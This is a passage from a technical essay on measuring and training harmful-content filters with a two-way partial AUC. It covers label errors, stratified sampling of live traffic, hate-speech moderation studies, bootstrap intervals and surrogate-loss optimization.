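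The same can happen with the highest-scoring items labeled benign. Reviewers who recheck only these will find harmful items that the filter was right to block. They won't find high-scoring benign items mislabeled as harmful, which inflate the TPR, or low-scoring harmful items mislabeled as benign.

In a fairer procedure, reviewers check the highest-scoring benign items and the lowest-scoring harmful items from every filter in the comparison, plus a random sample of the other items, some labeled benign and some labeled harmful. They apply the written policy without seeing the scores or existing labels. After each round of corrections, the evaluator sorts the items again, because removing ten mislabeled items from the top 20 brings in about ten that nobody has checked. Checking stops when every item under the cap has a verified label. The evaluator uses the random sample to estimate how many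 errors remain elsewhere.

Relabeling every item avoids having to choose which ones to relabel, but it takes more work. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combines nine safety datasets, totaling 32,460 items, under one set of 15 categories. Several language models check the labels, and people then adjudicate. This method treats all guards alike unless one makes the same errors as the models checking the labels, such as classifying the same harmful prompt as safe.

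Such shared mistakes are harder to deal with than random ones. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) makes this point about a different statistic, the gap between how well models rank matched safe and unsafe cases and how well they classify them at a fixed cut-off. Randomly swapping the labels in a share ε of the pairs multiplies the expected gap by 1 − 2ε, which can only shrink it, but errors that depend on the model's score could enlarge it.

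### Disagreement about what is harmful

Some labels are disputed rather than wrong. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had three annotators label each of 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. All three agreed on 93.4% of tweets, partly because most tweets are plainly neutral. The disputed 6.6% far outnumber the hateful tweets, which made up 0.7% on average. Many disputes may be over whether a tweet is offensive or neutral, but those tweets can still be among the highest-scoring benign items.

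The choice of policy can matter even more than the choice of annotators. HateDay counts attacks on political groups, such as a German tweet calling the Greens vermin, as hate speech. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) used tweets from the same day but followed Twitter's own policy, which covers groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion and gender. About 1.0% of German tweets were hateful under HateDay's definition and about 0.25% under Twitter's. Most of the tweets labelled harmful under the broader definition would therefore be labelled benign under the narrower one, and a filter trained on the broader definition would give many of them high scores.

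HaloGuard 2.0's developers separate labeling errors from policy disagreements, cases where a benchmark follows a different rule from the guard. This distinction is sensible, but a developer who removes both from the test set should publish results with and without the removals. Otherwise a guard's score can rise whenever its developer decides that a failure was a policy disagreement.

When reasonable reviewers disagree, the evaluator can calculate the two-way partial AUC three times, once counting disputed items as harmful, once counting them as benign, and once leaving them out. If the top-ranked filter changes, the operator needs to clarify the policy before choosing a filter.

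### Estimating both rates on live traffic

After launch, reviewers often see only the items that a filter blocks. Labels on those items are enough to estimate precision, but not TPR, because the harmful items that the filter missed are among those that passed. A simple random sample of all traffic would include missed items, but at a prevalence of 0.1%, reviewers would have to label about 1,000 items to find one that is harmful.

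A more efficient method divides traffic into score bands and samples the high-scoring bands more heavily. The table gives an invented example for a service with 10 million requests a day that blocks requests scoring above 0.9.

| Score band | Requests | Labeled | Harmful among labeled | Estimated harmful | Estimated benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 (blocked) | 60,000 | 600 | 90 | 9,000 | 51,000 |
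| 0.5 to 0.9 | 240,000 | 1,200 | 6 | 1,200 | 238,800 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 1,700,000 | 1,700 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,699,000 |
| Below 0.1 | 8,000,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 8,000,000 |

In the top band, reviewers label one request in 100, so each labeled request represents 100. In the lowest band, each represents 4,000. In general, an item with sampling probability p gets a weight of 1 ÷ p, and

estimated TPR = total weight of blocked harmful items ÷ total weight of all harmful items,

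estimated FPR = total weight of blocked benign items ÷ total weight of all benign items.

The estimated TPR is 9,000 ÷ 11,200 = 80%, and the estimated FPR is 51,000 ÷ 9,988,800 = 0.51%. Without the weights, the same labels would give a TPR of 93% and an FPR of 9.4%, because the sample heavily over-represents high-scoring requests. To estimate the two-way area, you weight each harmful-benign pair by the product of its two weights. The weights also determine which items count as the top 1% of benign traffic and the bottom 20% of harmful traffic.

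A simple random sample of 5,500 requests would contain only about six harmful ones, compared with 97 in this sample. But the TPR still depends heavily on the lowest band. Reviewers found no harmful requests there, but a single one would have represented 4,000 and lowered the TPR to 59%. Even with none found, the 95% upper confidence limit for that band is about 12,000 harmful requests, which would lower the TPR to 39%. The FPR is much more certain because most benign traffic passes the filter, whatever reviewers find in the lower bands.

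Labeling mistakes also matter most in the lowest band. If reviewers mislabel one benign request in 1,000 as harmful, they will produce about two false cases among 2,000, which become 8,000 harmful requests after weighting. A second reviewer should therefore check every harmful label from a low-scoring band, along with some of the benign ones.

The method only works if every item has some chance of selection. In the 2026 Twitter study, Tonneau and colleagues drew one sample in which a tweet's chance of selection was proportional to its likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. About 67% of hateful tweets had no likes, replies or shares in that time, so they could not appear in the sample and no weighting could make up for their absence. The researchers used a separate random sample to estimate prevalence. A team that samples only blocked requests has the same problem, because the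 harmful requests its filter missed have no chance of selection.

### Appeals and published error rates

The FPR is the number of benign items wrongly blocked divided by the number of all benign items, including those that passed. Some platforms let users appeal against removals, but dividing successful appeals by removals does not give the FPR, because it uses the wrong denominator and misses wrongful blocks that nobody appealed.

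In the example above, the filter wrongly blocks 51,000 requests. If 2% of the affected users appeal and 80% of the appeals succeed, there will be 816 successful appeals. That is 1.4% of the 60,000 blocks, although the FPR is 0.51% and 85% of blocks are wrong. A more convenient appeal button could double the 1.4% without any change to the filter. If the reviews are accurate, successful appeals give a minimum number of wrongful blocks, but they don't measure missed harm.

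The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Very large platforms must break these figures down by official EU language. Platforms must also report how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed. These reports can reveal large differences between languages or a sudden rise in reversals.

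The Act doesn't define a formula for the error rate, so one platform could report the share of removals that reviewers judge wrong, which is 1 minus precision, while another could report the share that it reversed after complaints. Neither figure is an FPR or measures how much harmful content the filter missed. To estimate a TPR, an outsider needs a sample that includes posts the platform left up. Tonneau and colleagues argued in 2024 that platforms' transparency reports omit detailed performance metrics or present them in ways that can mislead.

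### A day of hate speech on Twitter

The 2026 Twitter study used an unusually large sample of this kind. It started with all 375 million public tweets posted over 24 hours in September 2022. For each of eight languages and four mainly English-speaking countries, the researchers drew 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 in proportion to early engagement, for a total of 540,000. Three native speakers labeled each tweet, and the lead author reviewed every tweet that at least one of them called hateful. This recheck was also one-sided, but it didn't favor any classifier because the annotators' labels, rather than a classifier's scores, determined which tweets were reviewed.

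On average across languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months later. The researchers then tested whether better automated detection could have removed them. For each language, they chose the available classifier with the highest average precision, which was Google's Perspective API in all eight cases. Average precision ranged from 0.02 for Turkish to 0.31 for French.

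No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. Among the top 0.5% of tweets by score, 38% on average were offensive but not hateful, such as insults that didn't target a protected group. Others quoted hate speech to discuss it. Hateful tweets are so rare that even a perfect classifier could fill only about 58% of the top 0.5% with them. GPT-5.1, which gave only yes-or-no answers, also had very low precision when its recall was high.

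Yet the classifiers ranked tweets fairly well, with about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. Combining the averages, blocking that 3.2% would give a TPR of 50%, an FPR of about 3.1% and a precision of 4.5%. TPR at an FPR of 1% could then be at most 50%, so the two-way area would be zero with an FPR limit of 1% and a TPR floor of 80%. Performance would differ by language, but these classifiers are unsuitable for automatic removal within those bounds.

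They may still be useful for deciding what people review. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system that ranks tweets by hate score and early engagement and sends each of the highest-ranked tweets to three reviewers. With the staffing that X reported in 2023, this system would have prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. Preventing 80% would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue for English and 7.9% for all eight languages.

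The cost is manageable because 11% of hateful tweets receive 80% of the engagement. But the simulation uses engagement in the first ten minutes both to rank tweets and to measure the exposure that reviewers prevent. Reviewers who wait for that information can't prevent engagement that has already happened, so the result assumes that early engagement is a good guide to later engagement. It also assumes that reviewers correctly remove the hate they see, although the study's annotators agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

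In the earlier HateDay study, detectors' average precision was 9.4% on representative tweets, 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short functional tests. Part of this difference arises because hate is rarer in real traffic, so the figures don't show how much worse the detectors rank real tweets.

### Commercial services and the groups they misjudge

An overall FPR can also hide which users a filter blocks. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries between March and August 2024. The table gives FPR and miss rate on three of their four datasets. ToxiGen consists mostly of implicit, machine-written hate speech and benign statements about the same groups, while HateXplain and Civil Comments contain more explicit human writing.

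| Service | ToxiGen: FPR / miss rate | HateXplain: FPR / miss rate | Civil Comments: FPR / miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% / 51.9% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 7.5% / 8.1% |
| Google | 39.1% / 35.5% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 58.4% / 1.8% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% / 63.9% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 20.4% / 28.1% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% / 33.2% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 17.1% / 25.6% |
| Perspective | 1.2% / 75.4% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 3.3% / 20.9% |

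(OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen is probably a misprint. Half of the items are hateful, so the reported accuracy of 70.3% and FPR of 5.6% imply a miss rate of about 54%.)

Perspective's FPR is 1.2% on ToxiGen and 42.3% on HateXplain, so neither figure is a general FPR for the service. These datasets are also much harder than ordinary posts, and the services may have changed since 2024. The audit is better evidence about which benign posts the services wrongly flag than about how many posts a website would wrongly remove.

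The differences between target groups were large. ToxiGen has 200 hateful and 200 benign statements about Jewish people, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400. Even if it flagged every hateful statement, it also flagged at least 185 benign ones, an FPR of at least 92.5%. In another test, Hartmann and colleagues swapped identity words in otherwise identical sentences. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores in every sample and for every service. This moves harmless posts about a group toward the top of the benign scores, where they make up a disproportionate share of the false positives allowed by the FPR cap.

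Two of the researchers also reviewed a sample of errors by hand. Depending on the service, they coded 2% to 13% of apparent false positives as real hate speech and were unsure about another 9% to 17%. Label errors therefore explain some, but not most, of the false positives. Common causes of false positives included neutral mentions of a group, descriptions of hateful events, and slurs that members of a group had reclaimed.

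Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, found a similar pattern in AutoMod, the moderation tool on the streaming site Twitch. At its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged only 22% of hateful messages. When the researchers added slurs to messages that had passed, it removed all of them. Yet it blocked up to 89.5% of benign examples that used sensitive words to educate or empower. If a filter relies on such words, lowering its threshold to catch more hate would also block more of these benign examples.

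To compare groups, Hartmann and colleagues used a "pinned" AUC, calculated on a dataset made up of half posts about one group and half a random sample of all posts. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues had already warned in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) that this measure is unreliable when groups have different shares of harmful posts. Hartmann and colleagues balanced their datasets within each group, which should reduce that problem. But a pinned AUC also combines different kinds of error in one number.

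Borkan and colleagues propose three separate AUCs instead:

| Harmful posts from | Benign posts from | A low value means |
|---|---|---|
| The group | The group | The classifier separates posts about the group poorly |
| Everyone else | The group | Benign posts about the group are likely to be false positives |
| The group | Everyone else | Harmful posts about the group are likely to be misses |

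Suppose a classifier adds the same amount to the score of every post about Muslims. The AUC in the first row doesn't change, because the order within the group stays the same, but the AUC in the second row falls. Like any full AUC, both include thresholds that no operator would use, so an operator with a single threshold for everyone should also report each group's FPR and TPR at that threshold. Estimating these rates for a small group takes extra labels, since 200 benign posts are too few to distinguish an FPR of 0.1% from one of 0.5%.

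## Estimating the measure and its uncertainty

An evaluator who has scores and labels can compute the two-way partial AUC in a few lines of code. Judging how far to trust the result is harder, because strict bounds leave few test items in the calculation.

### The calculation

Suppose a test set has n₊ harmful and n₋ benign items, and the bounds are a TPR floor m and an FPR cap c.

1. Sort the harmful items from the lowest score up and keep the first k₊ = (1 − m) × n₊.
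2. Sort the benign items from the highest score down and keep the first k₋ = c × n₋.
3. Count the pairs of kept items in which the harmful item has the higher score.
4. Divide by k₊ × k₋ for the normalized value, or by n₊ × n₋ for the raw area.

With 500 harmful items, 2,000 benign items, a floor of 90% and a cap of 1%, the method keeps 50 harmful and 20 benign items, which form 1,000 pairs. If 540 of those pairs are in the right order, the normalized value is 0.54 and the raw area is 0.00054. When the ROC curve misses the acceptable region, the count is zero, so the method needs no extra check.

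The products in steps 1 and 2 are often not whole numbers. With 1,950 benign items and a cap of 1%, k₋ is 19.5. Yang and Ying round both numbers down, while the Python function documented in XCurve's *metric PartialAUROC* rounds the harmful number down and the benign number up. A third option is to keep 20 benign items and give the last one half weight, which matches the area under the curve exactly if there are no ties. The choice matters most when few items remain. With 1,500 benign items and a cap of 0.1%, rounding decides whether the result depends on one benign item or two.

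Floating-point error can also remove an item. In Python, (1 − 0.9) × 500 comes out slightly below 50, so rounding down gives 49. Rounding to the nearest whole number is safer when the product is within a tiny tolerance of it.

Yang and colleagues' benign cut-off keeps one item too many. It is the score at rank (1 − c) × n₋, counting from the lowest, and they keep every benign item at or above it. With 2,000 benign items and a cap of 1%, the cut-off is at rank 1,980, which leaves 21 items instead of 20. The extra item has a lower score than the others, so including it usually raises the result. In the earlier example with fifteen items, it would raise classifier A's normalized value from 0.25 to 0.75.

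This may explain part of a bias that Chaibub Neto and colleagues found in simulations. With 100 cases, the original estimator was more biased than their formula, and both biases were much smaller with 1,000. They suggest their formula did better because the software behind it interpolates between points on the curve. But on a real test set of 275 negative cases, with the floor at 0.4 and the cap at 0.6, one extra negative case can add at most 0.6 ÷ 275 = 0.0022 to the raw area. The original estimates exceeded the new ones by 0.0019 for one classifier and 0.0018 for the other, about what one extra case would add.

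Ties can cause much larger discrepancies. Chaibub Neto and colleagues also compared a logistic regression with a random forest at predicting deaths from sepsis. Both models used only age and sex, so many patients must have had identical scores. Even with 42,405 patients in the test set, the logistic regression's lead was 0.0099 by the original estimator and 0.0020 by the new one. The original estimator keeps every item tied at a cut-off and counts ties between the two classes as correct, which probably explains most of the gap. Keeping exactly k₊ and k₋ items fixes the extra items at the cut-off, since it doesn't matter which of the tied items remain, but it doesn't change how ties between the classes are counted.

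### Software

The R package tpAUC estimates the two-way area with the function tproc.est. The function takes the FPR cap as its first argument and the TPR floor as its second, and returns a single number (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2017, *Estimation and Inference of Two-Way pAUC, pAUC and pODC*, the package manual). The package's confidence-interval functions cover only one-way areas, so users must compute the uncertainty of a two-way area themselves.

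A vignette on R-universe gives a value for checking an installation. In a dataset of stroke patients from another R package, pROC, the blood marker S100β has a two-way area of 0.4187 with a cap of 0.8 and a floor of 0.2. The largest possible value with those bounds is 0.64.

Scikit-learn has no function for two-way partial AUC. The max_fpr option in its *sklearn.metrics.roc_auc_score* returns a one-way area on McClish's scale, and the function has no argument for a TPR floor. pROC accepts a range of either TPR or FPR, but not both. The Python library scio also computes only one-way areas. According to its documentation page, *AUC*, users can choose how to interpolate the curve, and the default is "pessimistic".

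Two other Python tools accept both bounds, but they interpret the argument min_tpr differently. In LibAUC's *Two-way pAUC*, setting min_tpr to 0.7 restricts the area to TPRs of at least 0.7. XCurve's documentation also describes min_tpr as a floor, but its formula uses the number as the share of harmful items to keep. A user who wants a floor of 90% would therefore need to enter 0.1. Entering 0.9 would keep 450 of 500 harmful items instead of 50. Any of these tools is worth testing first on a small example with a known answer, such as classifiers A and B.

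### Two sources of variance

A different test set drawn from the same traffic would give a different result. Yang and colleagues prove that, with enough items, the estimate is approximately normally distributed around the true area, provided the true curve enters the region. The variance has two parts, one from the choice of harmful items and one from the choice of benign items. It can be written as

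variance of the raw area ≈ Var( v(x₊) ) ÷ n₊ + Var( w(x₋) ) ÷ n₋.

As before, s₁ is the threshold at the TPR floor and s₂ is the threshold at the FPR cap. For a harmful item, v is the share of all benign items that score between s₂ and s₁ and above that item. For a benign item, w is the share of all harmful items that score between s₂ and s₁ and above that item. Both are easy to calculate from a test set. The standard error of the normalized value is the square root of the total, divided by (1 − m) × c.

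Both parts allow for the cut-offs being estimates. Suppose a test set contains more blatant threats than usual among its 500 harmful items. It then contains fewer subtle ones, so the 50 lowest-scoring harmful items include some that are easier than they should be, and the area is too large. Extra cake recipes among the benign items also raise the area, as in the previous section. Easy items therefore affect the area even though they are not in any of the pairs used to calculate it.

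Yang and colleagues tested the theory by simulating 1,000 datasets for each of several sample sizes and score distributions, with a floor of 40% and a cap of 60%. Their 95% intervals contained the true area 89% to 92% of the time with 30 items in each class, and 94% to 95% of the time with 200. That floor and cap enclose 36% of the ROC square, while a floor of 90% and a cap of 1% enclose 0.1%, so the simulations are weak evidence that the intervals work for a harmful-content filter.

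A second simulation gives some idea of what happens in smaller regions. The researchers compared two equally good classifiers using a test that should find a false difference 5% of the time. With a floor of 0.7 and a cap of 0.4, the true area was 0.003 out of a possible 0.12, and the test found a difference about 1% of the time, even with 200 items per class. They attribute this low rate to the small number of observations in the region. A test this conservative would also miss many real differences.

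### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by treating the test set as if it were the whole population and repeatedly drawing new test sets from it.

1. Draw n₊ harmful items at random from the harmful items, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Do the same for the n₋ benign items.
2. Sort both groups again, choose the hard items again, and recalculate the area.
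3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Use the standard deviation of the results as the standard error, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as a 95% interval.

Resampling the two classes separately keeps their sizes fixed, as they usually are in an assembled test set. This is the default for one-way areas in the R package described in *pROC* (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011). The paper reports that 2,000 repetitions give a good estimate of an interval's first significant digit, and 10,000 give a fair estimate of the second.

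In step 2, the evaluator has to choose the hard items again each time. If they selected the 50 harmful and 20 benign items once and resampled only those, the interval would leave out the uncertainty in the cut-offs.

To compare two filters on the same items, the evaluator draws one resample, calculates both filters' areas on it, and records the difference. Both filters must use the same resample, though their hard items may differ. Pairing makes the comparison more precise because an unusually difficult set of prompts tends to lower both results. If each filter's normalized value has a standard error of 0.106 and the two errors have a correlation of 0.8, the difference has a 95% margin of ±0.13, compared with ±0.29 if the filters are treated as tested on separate items. Two filters can therefore differ significantly even when their intervals overlap heavily.

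The bootstrap works poorly when the measure depends on very few items. In a resample of 2,000 benign items, the 20 highest scores come from only about 13 different items on average. If a filter ranks every harmful item in the sample above every benign one, the same is true in every resample, so the interval runs from 1 to 1 even though the filter could still misrank new items.

The interval also reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of test items, not from labeling errors or the randomness of training. In Akinrele and Gowda's study, training randomness changed one detector's TPR by tens of percentage points between runs.

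### An error in the published interval

Yang and colleagues print a formula for comparing two classifiers that makes the interval far too narrow. With D for the difference in area, their 95% interval is

D ± 1.96 × v ÷ √(n₊ + n₋),

where v is the standard deviation of the bootstrap differences. But v is already the standard error of D, and it shrinks as the test set grows. Dividing by the square root of the sample size adjusts for sample size a second time. The correct interval is D ± 1.96 × v.

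The error seems to come from the proof, which equates v² with a variance that doesn't depend on sample size. The equation would be correct if v² were multiplied by n₊ + n₋.

The paper's simulations can't have used the printed formula. With 50 items in each class, the formula would make the interval ten times too narrow, and two equally good classifiers would appear to differ 84% of the time. In the simulations, false differences appeared at most 5% of the time.

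Chaibub Neto and colleagues repeat the formula, and their published intervals appear to use it. Their test set for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, has 575 cases, and the margin on the difference is ±0.0014. Yet moving one negative case from the bottom of the ranking to the top could change a classifier's area by up to 0.0022. The next table multiplies their margins by the square root of the sample size.

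| Test set | Cases | Difference in area | Published 95% interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 575 | 0.0777 | 0.0763 to 0.0791 | 0.045 to 0.111 |
| Sepsis | 42,405 | 0.0020 | 0.00202 to 0.00203 | 0.001 to 0.003 |

Neither corrected interval includes zero, so logistic regression still beats the random forest on both datasets, though a smaller lead would not have remained significant. Using the uncorrected formula to compare filters on 2,500 items would give intervals 50 times too narrow, and almost every difference would appear significant.

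### How many items are enough?

The normal model from the section on bounds can show what precision to expect. Under this model, with a floor of 90% and a cap of 1%, a filter with an AUC of 0.999 has a true normalized value of 0.54. The table applies the variance formula to four test sets.

| Harmful items | Benign items | Hard items kept | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2,000 | 50 and 20 | ±0.21 |
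| 5,000 | 2,000 | 500 and 20 | ±0.16 |
| 500 | 20,000 | 50 and 200 | ±0.14 |
| 5,000 | 20,000 | 500 and 200 | ±0.07 |

With the smallest test set, the estimate could easily be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.75. In this example, using ten times as many benign items reduces the uncertainty more than using ten times as many harmful ones, and benign items are usually easier to find. A margin of ±0.05 would require about 8,600 harmful and 34,000 benign items.

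Each benign item is in 50 of the 1,000 pairs in the first row, so one badly misjudged benign prompt can put 50 pairs in the wrong order. The pairs are therefore not independent, and the true margin is nearly seven times the ±0.03 that 1,000 independent observations would give.

A lower false-positive cap requires proportionally more benign items. At a cap of 0.1%, only the two highest-scoring items in a set of 2,000 benign items fall within the cap, too few for any statistical method to estimate the area reliably.

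The evaluator should also check the sample size for FPR itself. If a filter at a threshold fixed in advance blocks none of n benign items, the 95% upper limit on its FPR is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If a classifier produces no false positives on 3,000 benign items, its FPR is probably below 0.1%. Showing that the FPR is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 benign items with no false positives.

Measuring a nonzero FPR is more demanding. For a standard error equal to a fraction r of the FPR, the number of benign items needed is

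n = (1 − FPR) ÷ (FPR × r²).

Estimating an FPR of 0.1% with a relative standard error of 20% requires about 25,000 benign items, of which the filter would block about 25. The 95% margin is then still about ±39% of the FPR. Reducing it to ±20% would take about 96,000 items.

TPR at a fixed FPR has the same difficulty. Robin and colleagues tested a neurological score on 141 stroke patients and estimated its TPR at an FPR of 10%. The 95% interval ran from 33% to 69%.

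### Near-duplicate prompts

All these calculations assume that the items are independent. Safety test sets often break this assumption because they contain a few hundred prompts and variants of each, or many harmful requests in the same jailbreak template. A filter that misjudges one variant will probably misjudge the others.

Suppose the 2,000 benign items are 500 prompts in four versions each, and all four versions get nearly the same score. The 20 highest-scoring items then represent about five different prompts. In the normal-model example, the true 95% margin rises from ±0.21 to ±0.34, but a bootstrap that resamples individual items would still give about ±0.21.

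The upper limit on FPR is even more sensitive to near-duplicate items. If 3,000 benign items are 300 prompts in ten near-identical versions each, finding no false positives rules out only FPRs above about 1%, rather than the 0.1% limit that 3,000 independent items would give.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues avoided this problem in the sepsis data by keeping one record per patient, which reduced 110,341 records to 84,811. An evaluator could similarly keep one version of each prompt. Resampling whole groups discards less data, and all versions of a prompt then enter or leave the resample together. Prompts might be grouped by template, source document or user. Near-duplicates from different classes, such as a harmful request and a benign rewrite of it, should also stay in the same group.

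For live traffic sampled by score band, the evaluator should resample within each band and apply the sampling weights each time.

### Bounds chosen after seeing the data

An evaluator who tries several bounds and reports the most favorable result will also get intervals that are too narrow. Robin and colleagues' stroke data show how much the choice of bounds can matter. They compared the neurological score with S100β, using one-way partial areas with a maximum possible value of 10%.

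| Range | Neurological score | S100β | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR from 0 to 10% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.8 |
| TPR from 90% to 100% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 0.005 |

Both results are correct, because the curves differ in only one of the two regions. Robin and colleagues needed a test with few false positives, so they used the first row and concluded that the two tests did not differ significantly. Someone with no prior reason to prefer either range could have picked the one that gave the conclusion they wanted.

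*The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* also warns that comparisons of partial areas can depend strongly on the chosen range and may lack statistical power. By contrast, *Simultaneous inference for partial areas under receiver operating curves* (2021) presents evidence that partial areas can be estimated more efficiently than the full AUC. Whether restricting the range helps or hurts depends largely on whether the curves differ within that range.

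An evaluator who compares two equally good filters at five pairs of bounds has a 23% chance of finding at least one difference significant at the 5% level, if the five tests are independent. Overlapping regions share many items, so the chance would be lower in practice, but still above 5%.

Picking the best of many filters causes a similar problem. Suppose we run ten equally good filters on the smallest test in the table above, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The highest of the ten normalized values will be about 0.07 too high on average.

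Yang and colleagues recommend fixing the bounds when designing the study. They note that users want a high floor and a low cap, but a large region with many items in it is better statistically. A pilot study can help find a compromise and work out how many items the main study needs, as long as the pilot items aren't reused in the main test set.

If the bounds are undecided, the evaluator can list a few candidates in advance and correct for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction divides the significance level by that number, so four comparisons would each use 1.25% instead of 5%. This is stricter than necessary when the regions overlap. *Simultaneous inference for partial areas under receiver operating curves* presents a test that covers several one-way areas at once, but the test would need to be extended to two-way areas. The evaluator can also choose the filter and bounds using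 one half of the data and report results from the other half, which needs no correction but makes the estimates less precise.

### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a two-way partial AUC or to reproduce it:

- the TPR floor and FPR cap, the reason for each, and whether the evaluator chose them before seeing any scores
- the number of harmful and benign items, and how many of each remain after applying the bounds
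- where the items came from, and how many distinct prompts, templates or users they represent
- the raw and normalized values, with the software and version that produced them
- the rules for rounding and ties, and the number of distinct scores
- a 95% interval, with the number of bootstrap repetitions and whether they resampled items or groups
- for each comparison, the paired difference and its interval
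- TPR at the cap and FPR at the floor, each with its own interval
- every filter and pair of bounds that the evaluator tried, including those that did badly
- the scores and labels themselves, if the evaluator can release them without publishing harmful prompts

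## Training a classifier to raise the measure

An evaluator can measure the two-way partial AUC with a sort and a count. Training a classifier to raise it is much harder, because sorting and counting don't give a useful gradient for updating the model.

### Why sorting and counting don't work

Classifiers usually learn by gradient descent. The training program computes a loss, a number that is lower when the model does better, and works out how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss. It then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

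A count of correctly ordered pairs gives no such direction, because it can stay the same when a score improves. In the earlier example, classifier A's hard harmful items score 0.60 and 0.40, and its hard benign items score 0.85 and 0.50. Raising the 0.40 to 0.45 would bring that harmful item closer to outranking the benign item at 0.50, but A would still order only one pair of four correctly.

The hard items also change as the model learns. Finding them after every update would mean scoring and sorting the whole training set, whereas deep learning works with small random batches. With an FPR cap of 1%, a batch of 60 benign items has a 55% chance of containing no hard ones. A simple workaround uses the highest-scoring benign items and lowest-scoring harmful items within each batch. But Zhu, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *When AUC meets DRO* that this method may not converge to the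 right objective, and that its error shrinks only with the square root of the batch size.

### A loss to replace the count

The usual solution to the counting problem is a surrogate loss, which changes smoothly with the gap between two scores. With a TPR floor m and an FPR cap c, the objective is to minimize

the average of ℓ( f(x₊) − f(x₋) ),

where x₊ ranges over the lowest-scoring share 1 − m of harmful items and x₋ over the highest-scoring share c of benign items. A common choice is ℓ(t) = (1 − t)². With this loss, raising A's score of 0.40 to 0.45 lowers the average from 1.42 to 1.36, so the model gets credit for the improvement.

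Yang and Ying call a surrogate consistent if minimizing it with unlimited data also maximizes the full AUC. The squared and logistic losses are consistent, but the popular hinge loss, max(0, 1 − t), is not.

### Finding the hard items

Yang, Xu and colleagues, extending their 2021 paper, replace the selection with weights. All pairs count, but harder ones count more. A harmful item with score f gets the weight ψ(1 − f), a benign item gets ψ(f), and the method multiplies each pair's loss by both weights. One choice is

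ψ(t) = t^(1 ÷ (γ − 1)), with γ > 2.

If γ is 3, a benign item that scores 0.81 gets a weight of 0.9, and one that scores 0.09 gets 0.3. Easy items keep some influence because a model trained without them may over-fit to quirks of the training data. The weights don't include the floor and cap, so developers have to tune γ until the model does well within those bounds on validation data.

Zhu and colleagues found an exact alternative. For each harmful item, consider every way of distributing weight over the benign items such that none gets more than 1 ÷ (c × n₋), where n₋ is the number of benign items. The highest possible weighted average of the losses puts all the weight on the share c of benign items with the largest losses. These are the highest-scoring ones, since the loss grows as the benign score rises. This worst-case average equals

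the minimum over s of [ s + (1 ÷ c) × average of max(L − s, 0) ],

where L is the loss for one pair and s is a threshold. Suppose the losses are 4, 2, 1 and 1, and c is 0.5. With s = 2, only the first loss exceeds the threshold, and the average excess is 0.5. The result is 2 + 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 3, the mean of the two largest losses. The training program can learn s along with the model and check which losses in a batch exceed it, so it never has to sort the full set. A second worst-case average, over the harmful items, applies the TPR floor.

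The exact objective isn't smooth, which slows training, so Zhu and colleagues also offer a soft version. It replaces the average over benign items with λ × log( average of exp(L ÷ λ) ), and treats the harmful items similarly. When λ is near zero, almost all the weight falls on the highest-scoring benign item, and raising λ spreads the weight more evenly across the benign items. Developers have to tune λ because it doesn't correspond to a particular cap.

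Zhou and colleagues' block-coordinate method, STACO, makes the exact version faster. The exact version needs a threshold for every harmful item. Zhu and colleagues' algorithm updates all of these thresholds at every step, while STACO updates only those of the harmful items in the current batch. Each harmful item also has a weight between 0 and 1 that tracks whether it is currently hard. STACO updates these weights with one batch of benign items and the model with another, so that sampling errors in the two steps are independent.

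Comparing items in pairs is slow, since a batch with 100 harmful and 900 benign items has 90,000 pairs. In two of their four variants, Yang, Xu and colleagues avoid this by rewriting their weighted squared loss as a sum over single items. Jiang, Xu and colleagues also use a sum over single items in *Closing the Approximation Gap of Partial AUC Optimization* (2025), but they select the hard ones with learned thresholds. Each item interacts only with a few learned values, such as the average score of the hard items in each class, so the same batch needs about 1,000 terms. The approximation error of their smoothed version shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ κ, where κ controls how sharp the selection is. Their other version removes this error by learning a selection weight for every training item. They call it unbiased, but they add a small penalty term to speed up training, which brings back some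 bias.

### What the guarantees cover

All the methods in the table replace the count with a surrogate loss. They differ in how they treat the selection and in how many training steps a deep network needs.

| Method | Selection of hard items | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Yang, Xu and colleagues, weights | Approximate | Under certain conditions, an upper bound on the surrogate loss |
| Zhu and colleagues, soft | Approximate | Nearly stationary point in about 1/ε⁴ steps |
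| Zhu and colleagues, exact | Exact | Nearly stationary point in about 1/ε⁶ steps |
| Zhou and colleagues | Exact | The same, with fewer steps for larger batches |
| Jiang and colleagues, smoothed | Error of order 1/κ | Nearly stationary point in about 1/ε³ steps |
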